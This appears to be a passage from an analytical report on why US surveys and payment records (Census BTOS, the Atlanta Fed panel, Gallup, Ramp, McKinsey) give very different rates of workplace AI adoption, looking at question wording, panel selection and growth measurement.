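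The RPS also suggests that the BTOS rate is too low. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, so at least 41% had an employer with at least one user. The employment-weighted BTOS rate was only 32%. Unlike the BTOS, the RPS covers government workers and the self-employed, and its opt-in panel may have too many AI users. Even so, the 32% rate could be right only if nearly every worker at AI-using firms used AI.

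The Census supplement shows that firms distinguish between use of AI by employees and use by the business. Employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function, and in some firms employees used AI although the business had not formally adopted it. For example, a plumbing company whose office manager asks a chatbot to reword a complaint letter might answer yes to the question about employees and no to the question about the business.

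SBU respondents also reported how many hours a week they used AI themselves. According to Allen, 35% used it for up to an hour in a typical week and 29% for between one and five hours. Yotzov and colleagues put the American average at 1.7 hours, counting these two groups as 0.5 and 3 hours and anyone who used AI for more than five hours as 7.5. That average implies that about 9% used it for more than five hours, so around 73% used it at all.

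This is close to the 78% for firms, and people would naturally count their own use when answering for their business. But they can't all have done so consistently, because only 54% ticked text generation with language models, which is probably what most of them used. Some seem to have treated their own chatbot as a personal tool, as some BTOS respondents probably did.

### Do executives know best?

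Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are the right people to ask because they have reason to be well informed about their own firms. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they also warned that BTOS respondents are typically not executives and may not know about their firm's AI use. The March revision leaves out this warning.

The concern is reasonable, because the payroll clerk who fills in a trucking company's government forms may not know that its dispatchers plan routes with machine learning.

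Goldschlag answers that Census researchers compared BTOS respondents of different ranks, from owners and top executives to administrative staff, and that the results suggest rank could explain only a modest difference in the overall rate. This is the most direct evidence in the dispute because all of those respondents answered the same question in the same survey. If the BTOS missed most AI use because junior staff didn't know about it, the executives who answer the survey should report far more.

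Goldschlag also points out that the leaders of small firms are more likely to answer surveys themselves. The BTOS should therefore be most accurate for small firms, yet it put their rate of AI use at about 18% in early 2026. Goldschlag compares this with the SBU's 78%, but large firms dominate that figure, which exaggerates the contrast. The estimate of 61% for the SBU's smaller firms is a fairer comparison and still leaves a gap of more than 40 points. The owner of a six-person company surely knows whether it uses AI, so respondents' ignorance can't explain a gap that large.

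Comparing ranks gives weaker evidence about large firms, because their top executives seldom fill in the BTOS. Still, ignorance could explain the whole gap between 37% and 91% only if nearly nine in ten of the large-firm respondents who didn't report AI use were wrong or unaware (54 / 63). That seems too many, particularly as respondents could say they didn't know, and only 10 or 11% of all BTOS respondents chose that answer.

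The Census Bureau runs cognitive tests of its survey questions and rewrites or drops those that respondents can't answer. BTOS respondents also predict their firms' AI use fairly well. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed (2026), which describes research by the Bureau of Economic Analysis. This suggests that respondents weren't guessing, although a respondent who overlooked the same software both times would also give consistent answers.

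Neither side is neutral, since two of Yotzov's co-authors, Davis and Bloom, helped create the SBU, and Goldschlag helped develop the Census Bureau's AI questions. For small firms, the evidence so far favors Goldschlag's argument, but it doesn't settle the question for large firms.

### Who joins a panel of executives

Executives who take a call from the Atlanta Fed and agree to answer its monthly surveys without pay may run better-organised firms than those who decline. In the SBU, more productive firms are more likely to use AI, so a panel that attracts well-run firms would produce a high adoption rate even if every answer were accurate and the results were weighted by employment.

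Yotzov and colleagues defend the panel by showing that its firms' growth in sales and employment has followed official figures for about ten years. However, they first adjusted the panel's figures to have the same average and variance as the official ones, so the match shows only that the firms' growth rises and falls with the economy. It doesn't show that the firms are typical in other ways, such as how keen they are on new software.

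Other Federal Reserve panels also find high adoption without using the SBU's list. In December 2025, the Richmond Fed asked firms in its region about AI. Kosakow and Waddell (2026) report in *Firms and Artificial Intelligence* that 70% gave employees access to AI tools and 56% used AI in their operations. The 70% includes the 40% of firms that provided only public tools, so that standard was easy to meet.

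The CFO Survey, which the Atlanta Fed runs with the Richmond Fed and Duke University, measured investment instead. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses 603 responses from that panel and 145 from related groups of finance executives. Nearly 60% of firms had invested in AI in 2025, including 80% of large firms and around half of small ones. Many of the amounts must have been small, since nearly 60% of the smaller firms planned to invest less than $20,000 in 2026.

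These rates are lower than the SBU's but much closer to the SBU's than to the BTOS's, so the technology list can't be the only cause. Something the Federal Reserve surveys have in common, such as which executives agree to take part, probably raises all their rates.

Even within such panels, the wording of the question matters a great deal. In June 2024, the Richmond Fed asked firms whether they had used AI to automate employees' tasks in the past two years, and only 16% said yes. Some of the increase since then must be growth, but it would be odd if most firms had gone from no AI to using it in their operations in 18 months. The 16% was also about three times the BTOS rate from early 2024, when the Bureau still asked about using AI to produce goods or services. The Richmond Fed's longer period would explain part of that difference, and its panel could explain some of the rest.

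The Atlanta Fed could separate the effect of the question from the effect of the panel by giving half of its firms the seven-item list and the other half the Census Bureau's question. With about 500 firms in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly ±6 points, which is small enough for a gap this large. If the second group's answers were near the BTOS rates for firms of the same size, the question would be the main cause, and if they stayed near 60 or 70%, the panel would be.

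### Are executives exaggerating?

Allen points to a gap between what executives and employees expect from AI as possible evidence that executives feel pressure to report using it. American executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 2.3% over three years and cut employment by 1.2%. Employees expected it to raise productivity by 0.9% and employment by about 0.5%. But the gap might also exist because executives know more about their firms' plans, or because employees prefer not to think about losing their jobs.

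Executives don't seem to be boasting in their other SBU answers. Among American executives, 91% reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on employment. Someone who ticked a technology just to look modern could easily have claimed some benefit from it too. The executives also reported using AI themselves for only 1.7 hours a week, compared with 1.8 hours for employees in a separate survey.

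Pressure could still affect doubtful cases. An executive who isn't sure whether the company's accounting software contains machine learning may be more likely to report using AI when investors and directors keep asking about it. That would raise the adoption rate without changing the reported productivity effects, so the productivity answers can't rule it out.

### Which survey Allen recommends

Allen recommends a different survey for each of three questions:

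- the BTOS for the share of American businesses that have adopted AI
- the RPS for the share of workers who use generative AI for their job
- the SBU as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools at work

The case for the BTOS is that its sample has a mix of firm sizes close to that of the whole economy. Firms with fewer than 50 employees are 95% of all firms and give 89.6% of BTOS responses, but only 38.2% of the SBU's. Even with a representative sample, though, the estimate depends on how the survey defines adoption. The main BTOS question gives too low a figure for the share of firms with at least one employee using AI, and the supplement's question about employees probably gives a better one.

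It makes sense to treat the SBU as an upper bound because firms rarely give every employee the same tools. If a hospital uses machine learning to read scans, all of its cooks and cleaners count towards the 78%. The 54% is more relevant to chatbot access. But neither figure is a strict limit, because an employee can use a free chatbot at a firm whose executive reports no AI use.

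## How can more workers use AI than say their employer has adopted it?

In February 2026, 50% of the employees in Gallup's survey used AI at work, but only 41% said their organisation had integrated it. This is possible because some people use AI that their employer didn't provide, or don't know what their employer has adopted. But much of the nine-point gap comes from a change in the survey. In May 2025, 40% of employees used AI and 44% said their employer had adopted it. Gallup then added a "don't know" option to the employer question, and the share reporting adoption fell below the share using AI.

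### Using AI without reporting that the employer has adopted it

Gallup asks employees whether, to the best of their knowledge, their organisation has implemented AI technology or tools "to improve organizational practices". The answer doesn't depend on whether they use AI themselves.

A sales representative who pays for a personal chatbot account could correctly say that their employer hasn't adopted AI. So could a school secretary whose head teacher allows chatbots but has never introduced one. An engineer who finds an AI assistant in the company's word processor may not know whether the company chose it or it arrived with an update. Conversely, a bus driver whose company plans its timetables with AI could say that their employer has adopted it without using AI at work themselves.

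If everyone who said their employer had adopted AI also used it, 9% of employees would be using AI without reporting that their employer had adopted it (50 − 41). The true share must be higher, because each employee who reports adoption but doesn't use AI means there is one more user who doesn't report it. Some employees certainly do report adoption without using AI, since Gallup has asked non-users at organisations with AI tools why they don't use them.

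Kemp reports that in organisations that make AI tools available, individual contributors had the lowest rate of frequent use of any job level in Gallup's data, at 46%. If these are the same organisations whose employees make up the 41% who said their employer had adopted AI, at least 19% of all employees both used AI and said their employer had adopted it (46% of 41%). Since 50% of employees used AI, at most 31% used it without saying so.

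A middle estimate needs one more assumption. Suppose 49% of employees in these organisations used AI frequently and 22% used it occasionally, the same occasional share as in the whole survey. Then 29% of all employees used AI and answered yes (0.71 × 41%), which leaves 21% who used it without answering yes.

| Share of all employees, February 2026 | Minimum | Middle estimate | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
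| Use AI and say their employer has adopted it | 41% | 29% | 19% |
| Use AI but don't say so | 9% | 21% | 31% |
| Say so but don't use AI | 0% | 12% | 22% |
| Neither | 50% | 38% | 28% |

In the middle estimate, about two in five AI users, or 21% of all employees, don't report that their employer has adopted AI. This figure is rough, and would fall to 17% if 32% of employees in adopting organisations were occasional users. It would rise if some organisations had integrated AI without giving most of their staff any tools, and in that case even the high estimate of 31% might be too low.

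### What the "don't know" option changed

| Gallup survey | Use AI | Say their employer has adopted AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, no "don't know" option | 40% | 44% | −4 |
| August 2025 | 45% | 37% | 8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 46% | 38% | 8 |
| February 2026 | 50% | 41% | 9 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 47% | 5 |
| August 2026 | 53% | 49% | 4 |

Through May 2025, employees who didn't know whether their employer had adopted AI had to guess. That month, 44% answered yes and 56% no. In August, with "don't know" added as an option, 37% answered yes, 40% no and 23% "don't know", according to Kemp. Gallup warns against comparing figures from before and after the change.

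If nothing else changed in those three months, 7 of the 23 points would have been yes answers under the old format and 16 would have been no answers. But the yes share had risen by 11 points over the previous year. At that pace, it would have reached about 47% in August under the old format, so 10 of the 23 points would have been yes answers.

In February 2026, about one in five employees were still unsure whether their employer had adopted AI. If they had guessed in the same proportions, between 47% and 50% of employees would have said yes to the old question, and most or all of the gap with AI use would have disappeared. Some workers, like the sales representative with a personal account, would still have used AI without saying yes, but about as many non-users would have said yes.

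Employees further from the decision to adopt AI were less sure whether their organisation had implemented it. In August 2025, 26% of individual contributors didn't know, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. Part-time, on-site and frontline employees were also less certain. A supermarket cashier, for example, is unlikely to know that head office forecasts demand with machine learning. AI use also rose with seniority. Kemp gives 69% for leaders, 55% for managers and 40% for individual contributors in the fourth quarter of 2025.

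In the survey, 45% of employees used AI but only 37% said their employer had adopted it, so at least 8% must have used AI without reporting adoption by their employer. Kemp concludes that some employees were using personal tools or didn't know about their organisation's AI strategy. That is probably right, but these figures are better evidence for it than the size of the unsure group, which Kemp relies on, because that group could consist entirely of people who never use AI.

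The gap has since halved, mainly because the share of employees answering yes rose by six points in the second quarter of 2026. Kemp argues in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that adoption itself grew, not just employees' awareness of it, because the share who were unsure stayed at one in five. That is the simplest explanation, but the unsure share could also have stayed steady if some employees went from "don't know" to yes when they heard about a tool their employer already had, while others went from no to "don't know".

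### Employees, firms and executives on the same subject

Three surveys give very different estimates of roughly the same quantity, the share of workers whose employer uses AI. The BTOS and SBU weight each firm by its number of employees, and the SBU counts any of seven technologies as AI.

| Source | Who answers | What they may not see | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, November 2025 to January 2026 | Whoever completes the firm's form | Tools in other departments and colleagues' own use | 32% |
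| Gallup, February 2026 | Employees at every level | Software used elsewhere in the organisation | 41% |
| SBU, November 2025 | Mostly senior executives | Employees' personal accounts | 78% |

The executives' 78% can be right only if many employees are wrong about whether their organisation has adopted AI. Even if everyone who was unsure in February worked for an organisation that had adopted it, Gallup's rate would be only about 61%. The other 17 points would have to come from the roughly 39% who answered no, so more than two in five of them would have been mistaken. That is possible if organisations use AI in work that most staff never see, such as demand forecasts or fraud checks.

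For the BTOS rate to be right, more than a fifth of the workers who answered yes (at least 9 of the 41 percentage points) would have to be wrong. This seems less likely, because it's easier to overlook software in another department than to imagine a tool the employer doesn't have. Some yes answers could also be correct under Gallup's question but not count in the BTOS, for example if a firm had introduced AI but hadn't used it in the previous two weeks.

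If the employers of the unsure group had adopted AI at the same rate as everyone else's, Gallup's figure would be about 51% (41 / 80), close to the SBU's 54% for language models alone. This may be the fairest comparison between the two surveys because employees probably notice chatbots more easily than other kinds of AI, but both figures are rough and could match by chance.

Gallup includes government employees, whom the two business surveys leave out. This probably makes little difference, because Makridis puts frequent AI use in early 2026 at about 29% in the private sector and in the mid-20% range among federal, state and local government workers.

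The difference between senior and ordinary staff already existed in 2024. Den Houter's *AI in the Workplace: Answering 3 Big Questions* reports that 93% of human resources chiefs at Fortune 500 companies told Gallup that year that their organisation had begun using AI, compared with 33% of all employees. Company size must explain much of that gap, because the employees worked for organisations of every size.

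Gallup's tracking page describes the August 2026 result as 49% "of U.S. organizations", but the figure is a share of employees.

### AI that the employer hasn't approved

Most recent figures on unapproved use come from commercial polls, and some are too high to describe American workers overall. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports a May 2026 poll of 1,020 employed adults by the career site Resume Now, in which 76% had used AI tools for work that they had found on their own. Gallup found only 52% using any AI at work that quarter, approved or not. Resume Now's respondents probably either were keener on AI than most workers or counted uses that people don't report to Gallup.

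An August 2025 survey by Cybernews has the same problem. It found 59% using unapproved tools, when Gallup's rate for all AI use was 45%. But 57% said their direct manager knew about their unapproved use and supported it, according to MarketingProfs. A manager who knows that the team uses a free chatbot might count it as adoption when answering a business survey, even if the IT department never approved it.

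Omni Calculator asked 918 employed adults in 2026 whether their employers had approved AI tools. For 42%, the tools were approved but optional, and another 22% were expected to use them. A further 28% could use AI but had no formal approval, and 5% were blocked from it. Gallup's 41% falls between the 22% who were expected to use AI and the 64% whose employers either approved or expected its use, as one would expect if some employees don't count permission as adoption.

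Lenovo's survey covers only large organisations, in 12 countries including the United States. Up to a third of its 6,000 respondents used AI without oversight from the IT department, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.

A more famous figure comes from a 2025 report by Project NANDA at MIT. Fortune (2025) reported that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. The 90% is a share of companies, so a company could presumably count even if most of its staff never used a chatbot. The report also didn't use a random sample of American companies. According to Makridis, it relied on interviews with people from 52 organisations, surveys of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and a review of publicly disclosed AI projects.

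Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) has the best sample, a randomly recruited panel. Among employed people who had used AI in the past week, 38% of those on free plans used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own subscription and 76% of those whose employer paid. So people do a good deal of work with tools their employer doesn't pay for, but the results don't show how many lacked permission to use them.

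Allen accepts that early surveys found a fair amount of AI use without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments, but doubts that it still explains much of the difference between surveys of workers and firms, because executives in the SBU already report such high adoption. This argument is convincing for the SBU. Executives who overlooked their staff's AI use would report too low a figure, but their 54% for language models is well above the 41% of workers in the RPS who used generative AI.

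Much unapproved AI use can't affect adoption rates because it happens at firms that already say they have adopted AI. A bank that provides a chatbot, for example, counts as an adopter even if half its analysts prefer their personal accounts.

Allen's argument is weaker for the BTOS because the survey's employment-weighted rate of 32% is lower than the share of workers who use AI. Employees' own use of AI could still explain part of that gap.

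### What firms reported about their employees' use

The U.S. Census Bureau added questions about employees' use of AI and generative AI to its BTOS supplement because data users had shown interest in the subject. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports the results alongside the rate for business functions.

| BTOS, November 2025 to January 2026 | Share of firms | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
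| Used AI in a business function | 18% | 32% |
| Employees used AI for work tasks | 23% | 41% |
| Difference in points | 5 | 9 |

As with Gallup's figures, the differences are minimums, so at least 5% of firms had employees who used AI but didn't themselves report using it in a business function. The actual share is higher, because some firms used AI in a business function although their employees didn't use it for tasks, as might happen at an online shop whose website answers customers automatically.

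Part of the difference arises because the question about employees covered six months, while the main question covered two weeks. Adjusting for this with RPS data would raise the main rates to about 21% and 37%, leaving gaps of two and four points.

The 41% in this table is the share of workers at firms where somebody used AI for a task, whether or not the firm had adopted it. It matches Gallup's 41% only by chance.

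It also looks too low compared with the Census Bureau's household survey of March 2026, which found that about 39% of workers had used AI on the job in the previous week. If only 41% of workers were at firms with any AI users, nearly everyone at those firms would have had to use AI that week. The household survey isn't limited to employees of private businesses, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

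The tasks that firms reported suggest why they missed some AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that, among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported its use for writing or editing and 50% for finding information or technical help. In the U.S. Census Bureau's household survey, workers reported using AI more often to search (37%) than to write (32%). The household question covered all AI, not just generative AI, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. But the person filling in a firm's form is more likely to know that a colleague drafts letters with a chatbot than that the colleague looks things up with one.

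## What do spending records and corporate surveys add?

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of the American businesses on Ramp's expense platform paid for an AI product in October 2026. Payment records include tools that the person who answers a firm's surveys may not know about. But Ramp's customers buy more AI than ordinary firms do, and a payment doesn't show how many employees use the product. The consulting firm McKinsey found a higher rate, 89%, in a survey answered mostly by executives around the world. Neither figure measures the same thing as Gallup's 50%, which is a share of employees.

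### How the Ramp AI Index works

Ramp supplies corporate cards and a bill-payment service, and the index covers more than 85,000 American businesses that use them. Software reads the merchant names and the individual items on receipts and bills. Ramp (2026) counts a business as an adopter in any month when it paid any amount for an AI product or service, so a dental practice with one $20 chatbot subscription counts as much as a bank that spends millions.

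Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* put the rate at 47.6% in February 2026. The nine-point rise since then may not all be real growth, because Ramp changed its method in June to track AI vendors better, as its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains.

Unlike surveys, payment records don't depend on people remembering the last two weeks, deciding what "AI" means or agreeing to reply. If an office manager has forgotten that the design team subscribes to an image generator, the monthly charge still appears. But it also appears if the team stopped using the tool in March and never cancelled. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, makes the same point about subscriptions that staff rarely use.

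The index misses free tools, AI built into other software, employees' personal accounts, and anything a business buys without using Ramp. In December 2025, only 4.3% of businesses on Ramp were paying Google for AI, but many others probably had its Gemini models at no extra charge through Google Workspace, the company's office software. An accounting firm that used only the AI in its email and documents would count as a non-adopter. The index may start to count more built-in AI, since Ramp's *2026 Summer Business Spending Report* (2026) found that software companies increasingly charge for AI features, but the index can include only charges that are identifiable on the bill.

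### Are Ramp's customers typical?

Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) describes the company's customers as more "tech-forward" than typical American businesses. Goldschlag argues that, without proper reweighting, their spending can't show how AI use is changing nationally.

Reweighting Ramp's index by firm size wouldn't bring it down to the Census Bureau's BTOS rate, which was 24.6% in early October. In September 2026, Ramp's rate was 55.9% overall, 50.0% for small businesses, 62.5% for medium-sized ones and 65.7% for large ones. These rates imply that small businesses, which Ramp defined in the spring as having fewer than 25 employees, make up only 53 to 62% of the index. They make up far more of the economy, but giving them their true share could lower the overall rate only to a little over 50%.

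Reweighting by industry wouldn't close the gap either, because Ramp's rates are much higher within each industry.

| Spring 2026 | Ramp: paid for AI in the month | BTOS: used AI in the last two weeks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and technology | 77% | 39.7% | 1.9 |
| Finance | 68% | 33.9% | 2.0 |
| Retail | 44% | About 14% | About 3 |
| All businesses | 50.4% | 19.8% | 2.5 |

Even Ramp's lowest published industry rate in September, 33.0% for accommodation and food services, was above the BTOS rate for the whole economy. A restaurant that chooses a new expense platform probably differs from other restaurants in ways that size and industry don't explain.

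Venture capital is one such difference. In March 2026, 80% of the venture-backed businesses on Ramp paid for AI, according to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026). If these businesses were a fifth of Ramp's customers, the rate among its other customers would be 43%. About half of Ramp's customers would have to be venture-backed for the rate among the others to match the BTOS rate. Venture-backed businesses therefore probably explain some of the gap but not most of it.

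JPMorganChase, which has a much broader range of customers, found far fewer paying for AI. Its report *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses payment records from 4.6 million small businesses that operated between 2019 and 2025. By the end of 2025, 26.1% of those with employees had paid for an AI service at least once. Among businesses without employees, which the BTOS leaves out, the share was 15.3%.

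Among businesses on Ramp, 46.6% paid for AI in December 2025 alone. Chase's rate was 20 points lower, although it counts every business that had ever paid and so should have been higher, other things being equal. Ramp's larger firms explain only part of the difference. If its small businesses were about six points below its average, as they were in September 2026, their rate was still about 41%. Chase may also miss subscriptions that its customers pay for with another bank's card. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that Ramp's customer base raises its rate considerably. Chase (2026) later put paid AI use in the mid-teens, using its business card data for July 2026.

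The federal government may eventually have its own spending figures. Goldschlag reports that the 2025 round of the Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey is due to ask businesses in many industries what they spend on AI. The results will be slow to arrive, since as of mid-2026 the survey's latest published data were for 2023.

### Ramp's argument that the Census Bureau undercounted

Ramp has argued since 2025 that the Census Bureau's rate was implausibly low. Its *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributes this mainly to the old BTOS question about "producing goods or services". The Bureau's own interviews support the complaint, since some businesses that first answered no turned out to be using AI for hiring or accounting.

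Ramp was right about the wording, but the new question closed only about a fifth of the gap between Ramp's rate and the BTOS rate. That gap was about 35 points in November 2025, when Ramp's rate was 45%.

When Ramp (2025) introduced the index, it called the criticism that its customers are unusual "fair" but replied that the true rate might be higher still, because the index leaves out free tools and personal accounts. These omissions are a good reason to think that more than 56.8% of Ramp's customers use AI. But the index could still overstate adoption among American businesses as a whole, because Ramp's customers are unusual.

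Ramp also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells tools for controlling business spending, including one for AI, and businesses are more likely to want them if they believe AI is "the fastest-growing, most under-managed spend category", as Ramp calls it in its spring report. This doesn't make the payment records wrong, and Ramp publishes their main limitations. But in the same report, Ramp announces that more than half of "U.S. businesses" pay for AI, when the figure covers businesses on Ramp. Later, when its rate was still below 60%, Ramp wrote that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%".

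The St. Louis Fed also says the September figure covers more than half of "all businesses", but the title of its data series refers to "Ramp Businesses".

### Why payments can't be turned into a number of users

Payment records can show the same adoption rate among firms whether few or many of their workers use AI. Suppose every firm had ten employees, 56.8% of firms paid for AI, and nobody used free tools. The share of workers using AI would be 5.7% if each paying firm had one user and 56.8% if everyone at those firms used it.

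The amount a business spends on AI doesn't show how many of its employees use it. Kharazian reports that the median paying business on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee in October 2026. For a firm of 50 people, that is $816 a month, which could buy 27 subscriptions at $30 each or cover one engineer's heavy use of a coding tool. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, so high spending often reflects a few intensive users.

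Small bills give a little more information about how many employees use AI. In Chase's data, 63% of the small businesses that paid for AI in 2025 spent no more than $40 a month, and entry-level subscriptions cost $20 to $30. A ten-person estate agency in that group could pay for one or two accounts, though more of its staff might use AI by sharing a login or using free versions.

### Who answers McKinsey's survey?

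*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a McKinsey online survey that 1,719 people in 97 countries answered in May and June 2026. Of these respondents, 89% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. In describing its methods, McKinsey doesn't say how it recruited them.

Most of the respondents seem to be senior. The survey included a question about personal experience with AI that went only to people who used it in their role. Of those 1,490 people, 72% were top executives or senior managers and 13% were individual contributors. These AI users made up 87% of everyone in the survey, compared with the 52% of employees in Gallup's survey that quarter who used AI at work at all. Even among leaders in Gallup's data, the rate was 69% in late 2025.

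Large companies are heavily represented too, since 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of the world economy, which keeps a country with many respondents from dominating the result but doesn't correct for seniority or company size. The 89% therefore isn't the share of the world's companies that use AI, and it isn't an estimate for the United States.

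McKinsey asks whether an organisation uses AI at all, while Gallup asks employees whether they use it themselves, so the gap between 89% and 50% doesn't show that companies are far ahead of their workers. If an insurer with 20,000 employees uses AI only in its marketing department, a manager there can correctly answer yes to McKinsey, while almost all of the staff would be non-users in Gallup's survey. Gallup's closest equivalent is the share of employees who said their organisation had adopted AI, which was 47% in the second quarter of 2026. The samples still differ, because McKinsey surveyed mostly senior people in 97 countries and Gallup surveyed American employees at every level.

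McKinsey's other well-known figure, 37%, is the share of respondents who credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes), not an adoption rate. A company can use AI every day without any visible effect on profit, so the 37% doesn't contradict either the 89% or Gallup's 50%.

The 37% figure also depends on respondents' judgement. To know what AI added to profit, a respondent would need to know what the company would have earned without it, and few companies have a good estimate. In addition, 91% of the American executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey reported no effect on productivity. The two surveys cover different outcomes and different samples, but it is hard to see how AI could have raised profits so widely while leaving productivity unchanged almost everywhere. McKinsey's respondents may work for companies further ahead with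 AI, or they may credit it more readily.

### What AI companies know about their users

Anthropic and OpenAI have records of what people ask their chatbots to do, which surveys can capture only roughly. Researchers sort the conversations by subject and match them to the tasks that make up different occupations. According to Goldschlag, Anthropic's first study, in 2025, found that about half of the use of its models was for software development and writing. In 36% of occupations, people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, published the same year, found that writing was the most common work task.

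These results describe conversations rather than workers. If one programmer sends a chatbot 90 messages and nine nurses send one each, 91% of the messages are about programming, although nine of the ten users are nurses. Matching conversations to occupations is also imprecise, because a student debugging homework is doing one of a programmer's tasks, and a tenant asking about a lease may be mistaken for a paralegal.

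To calculate the share of workers who use AI in their jobs, an AI company would need to know which of its users had jobs and which conversations were for work. It would also have to count each person only once, even if they had several accounts or used a competitor's chatbot, and then compare the total with the number of all workers. Its own records don't cover people who use only other companies' products or no AI at all.

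Goldschlag proposes that AI companies share data with the federal statistical agencies, which could match the businesses that buy AI services to official records. The agencies could then calculate paid adoption by firm size and industry without relying on one expense platform's customers. They still couldn't count the employees who use each subscription, or the firms where people use only free tools.

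## Do the surveys agree on how fast use is growing?

Gallup and the RPS report different shares of workers using AI but similar growth. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the adoption rate rose by 12 percentage points in Gallup's survey and by 10 in the RPS, a difference small enough to be sampling error. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, however, growth had stopped by late 2025.

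| Quarter | Gallup, any use | Gallup, frequent use | Gallup, daily use | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 21% | 11% | 4% | – |
| Q2 2024 | 27% | – | 4% | – |
| Q3 2024 | – | – | – | 33.3% |
| Q4 2024 | – | – | – | 31.0% |
| Q1 2025 | – | – | – | 32.7% |
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% | 35.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | 37.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 40.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 43.4% |
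| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 45.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | – |

Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* provides the earliest Gallup rates, except the 2023 rate for daily use, which comes from The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job*. The 27% for 2024 is the 2025 rate minus the 13-point rise that The Common Sense reports between the two years. Bick and colleagues last updated the RPS series in August 2026, with data through May.

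### Growth in points and in percent

A rise from 40% to 52% is 12 percentage points, but it also means the share of workers using AI grew by 30% (12 / 40).

| Series | Period | Change in rate | Points | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, any use | Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | 40% to 52% | 12 | 30% |
| Gallup, any use | August 2025 to August 2026 | 45% to 53% | 8 | 18% |
| RPS | Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | 35.1% to 45.2% | 10 | 29% |
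| RPS | November 2024 to November 2025 | 31.0% to 40.7% | 10 | 31% |
| Pew, at least some work done with AI | 2024 to September 2025 | 16% to 21% | 5 | 31% |
| BTOS, old wording | Year to September 2025 | About 5.7% to 9.6% | 4 | 68% |
| BTOS, new wording | November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 7 | 42% |

Under its old wording, the BTOS had the slowest growth in the table in percentage points but the fastest in percent, because it started from such a low rate. Comparisons between groups of workers also depend on whether growth is measured in points or percent. In Gallup's data, the share of workers using AI at all rose from 28% to 66% in remote-capable jobs between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, and from 15% to 32% in other jobs. Kemp describes growth in the other jobs as slower, and in points it was less than half as fast. But AI use more than doubled in both groups, growing by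 136% in remote-capable jobs and 113% in the others.

The starting quarter matters too. The RPS rate dipped in late 2024, probably by chance, so growth over the following year was 31% measured from November but only 12% measured from August. Rates for smaller groups fluctuate much more. Bick and colleagues report that the rate in business and financial occupations fell from 48% in late 2024 to 31% a quarter later, then reached 58% by the end of 2025. Much of this swing is probably also due to chance, since more than a third of the AI users in these jobs are unlikely to have stopped using it over one winter and then started again.

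### Why surveys with different levels can agree on growth

A survey that makes the same error every time can still measure growth correctly. Suppose the true adoption rate rises from 30% to 40%. A survey that always overestimates the rate by ten points would show a rise from 40% to 50%, which is the right growth in percentage points but too low in percent. A survey that always misses half of the users would show a rise from 15% to 20%, which is right in percent but too low in points.

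Pew's question resembles the second case because it counts only workers who do at least "some" of their work with AI. Over roughly the same year, Pew's figure rose by half as many percentage points as the RPS figure but grew by the same percentage. The match in percentage growth could be partly luck. If Pew's 2024 sample was about as large as its 2025 one, the margin of error on the five-point rise is around ±2 points, and the true growth could be anywhere from about 20% to 45%.

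The gap between the Gallup and RPS estimates has stayed between about 5 and 8 points since mid-2025, with no clear trend. One would expect this if the causes of the gap, such as Gallup's frequency scale and broader definition of AI, add a similar number of users each quarter.

Comparisons of a survey's results over time are unreliable if the survey's error changes. The most obvious cause is a change to the question, as when Gallup added "don't know" to its question about employers. But the error can also change while the wording stays the same. If people start to think of their search engine as AI, more of them will say they use AI at work, even if they work the same way as before.

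A very low threshold causes a different problem, because little growth is left to measure once nearly everyone has passed it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports a survey of senior executives in seven countries in mid-2026. On balance, they expected only another 4% of firms to start using AI over the next three years. Firms that already use AI could use it ten times as much without changing the adoption rate.

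### The survey that found a plateau

Hartley and colleagues found that use of generative AI at work rose sharply in early 2025 and then levelled off in the mid-to-high 30s in percentage terms. The RPS asked the same question, but its rate rose by 5.7 points over the last two quarters of 2025.

Sampling error could explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Hartley and colleagues had about 4,200 respondents in each survey. If weighting reduced precision as much as it did in Gallup's survey, the margin of error on a change between two of their surveys is about ±3 points. The same calculation gives nearly ±3 points for the RPS. The margin on the difference between the two changes is then about ±4 points, which is less than the observed difference of 5.7 points.

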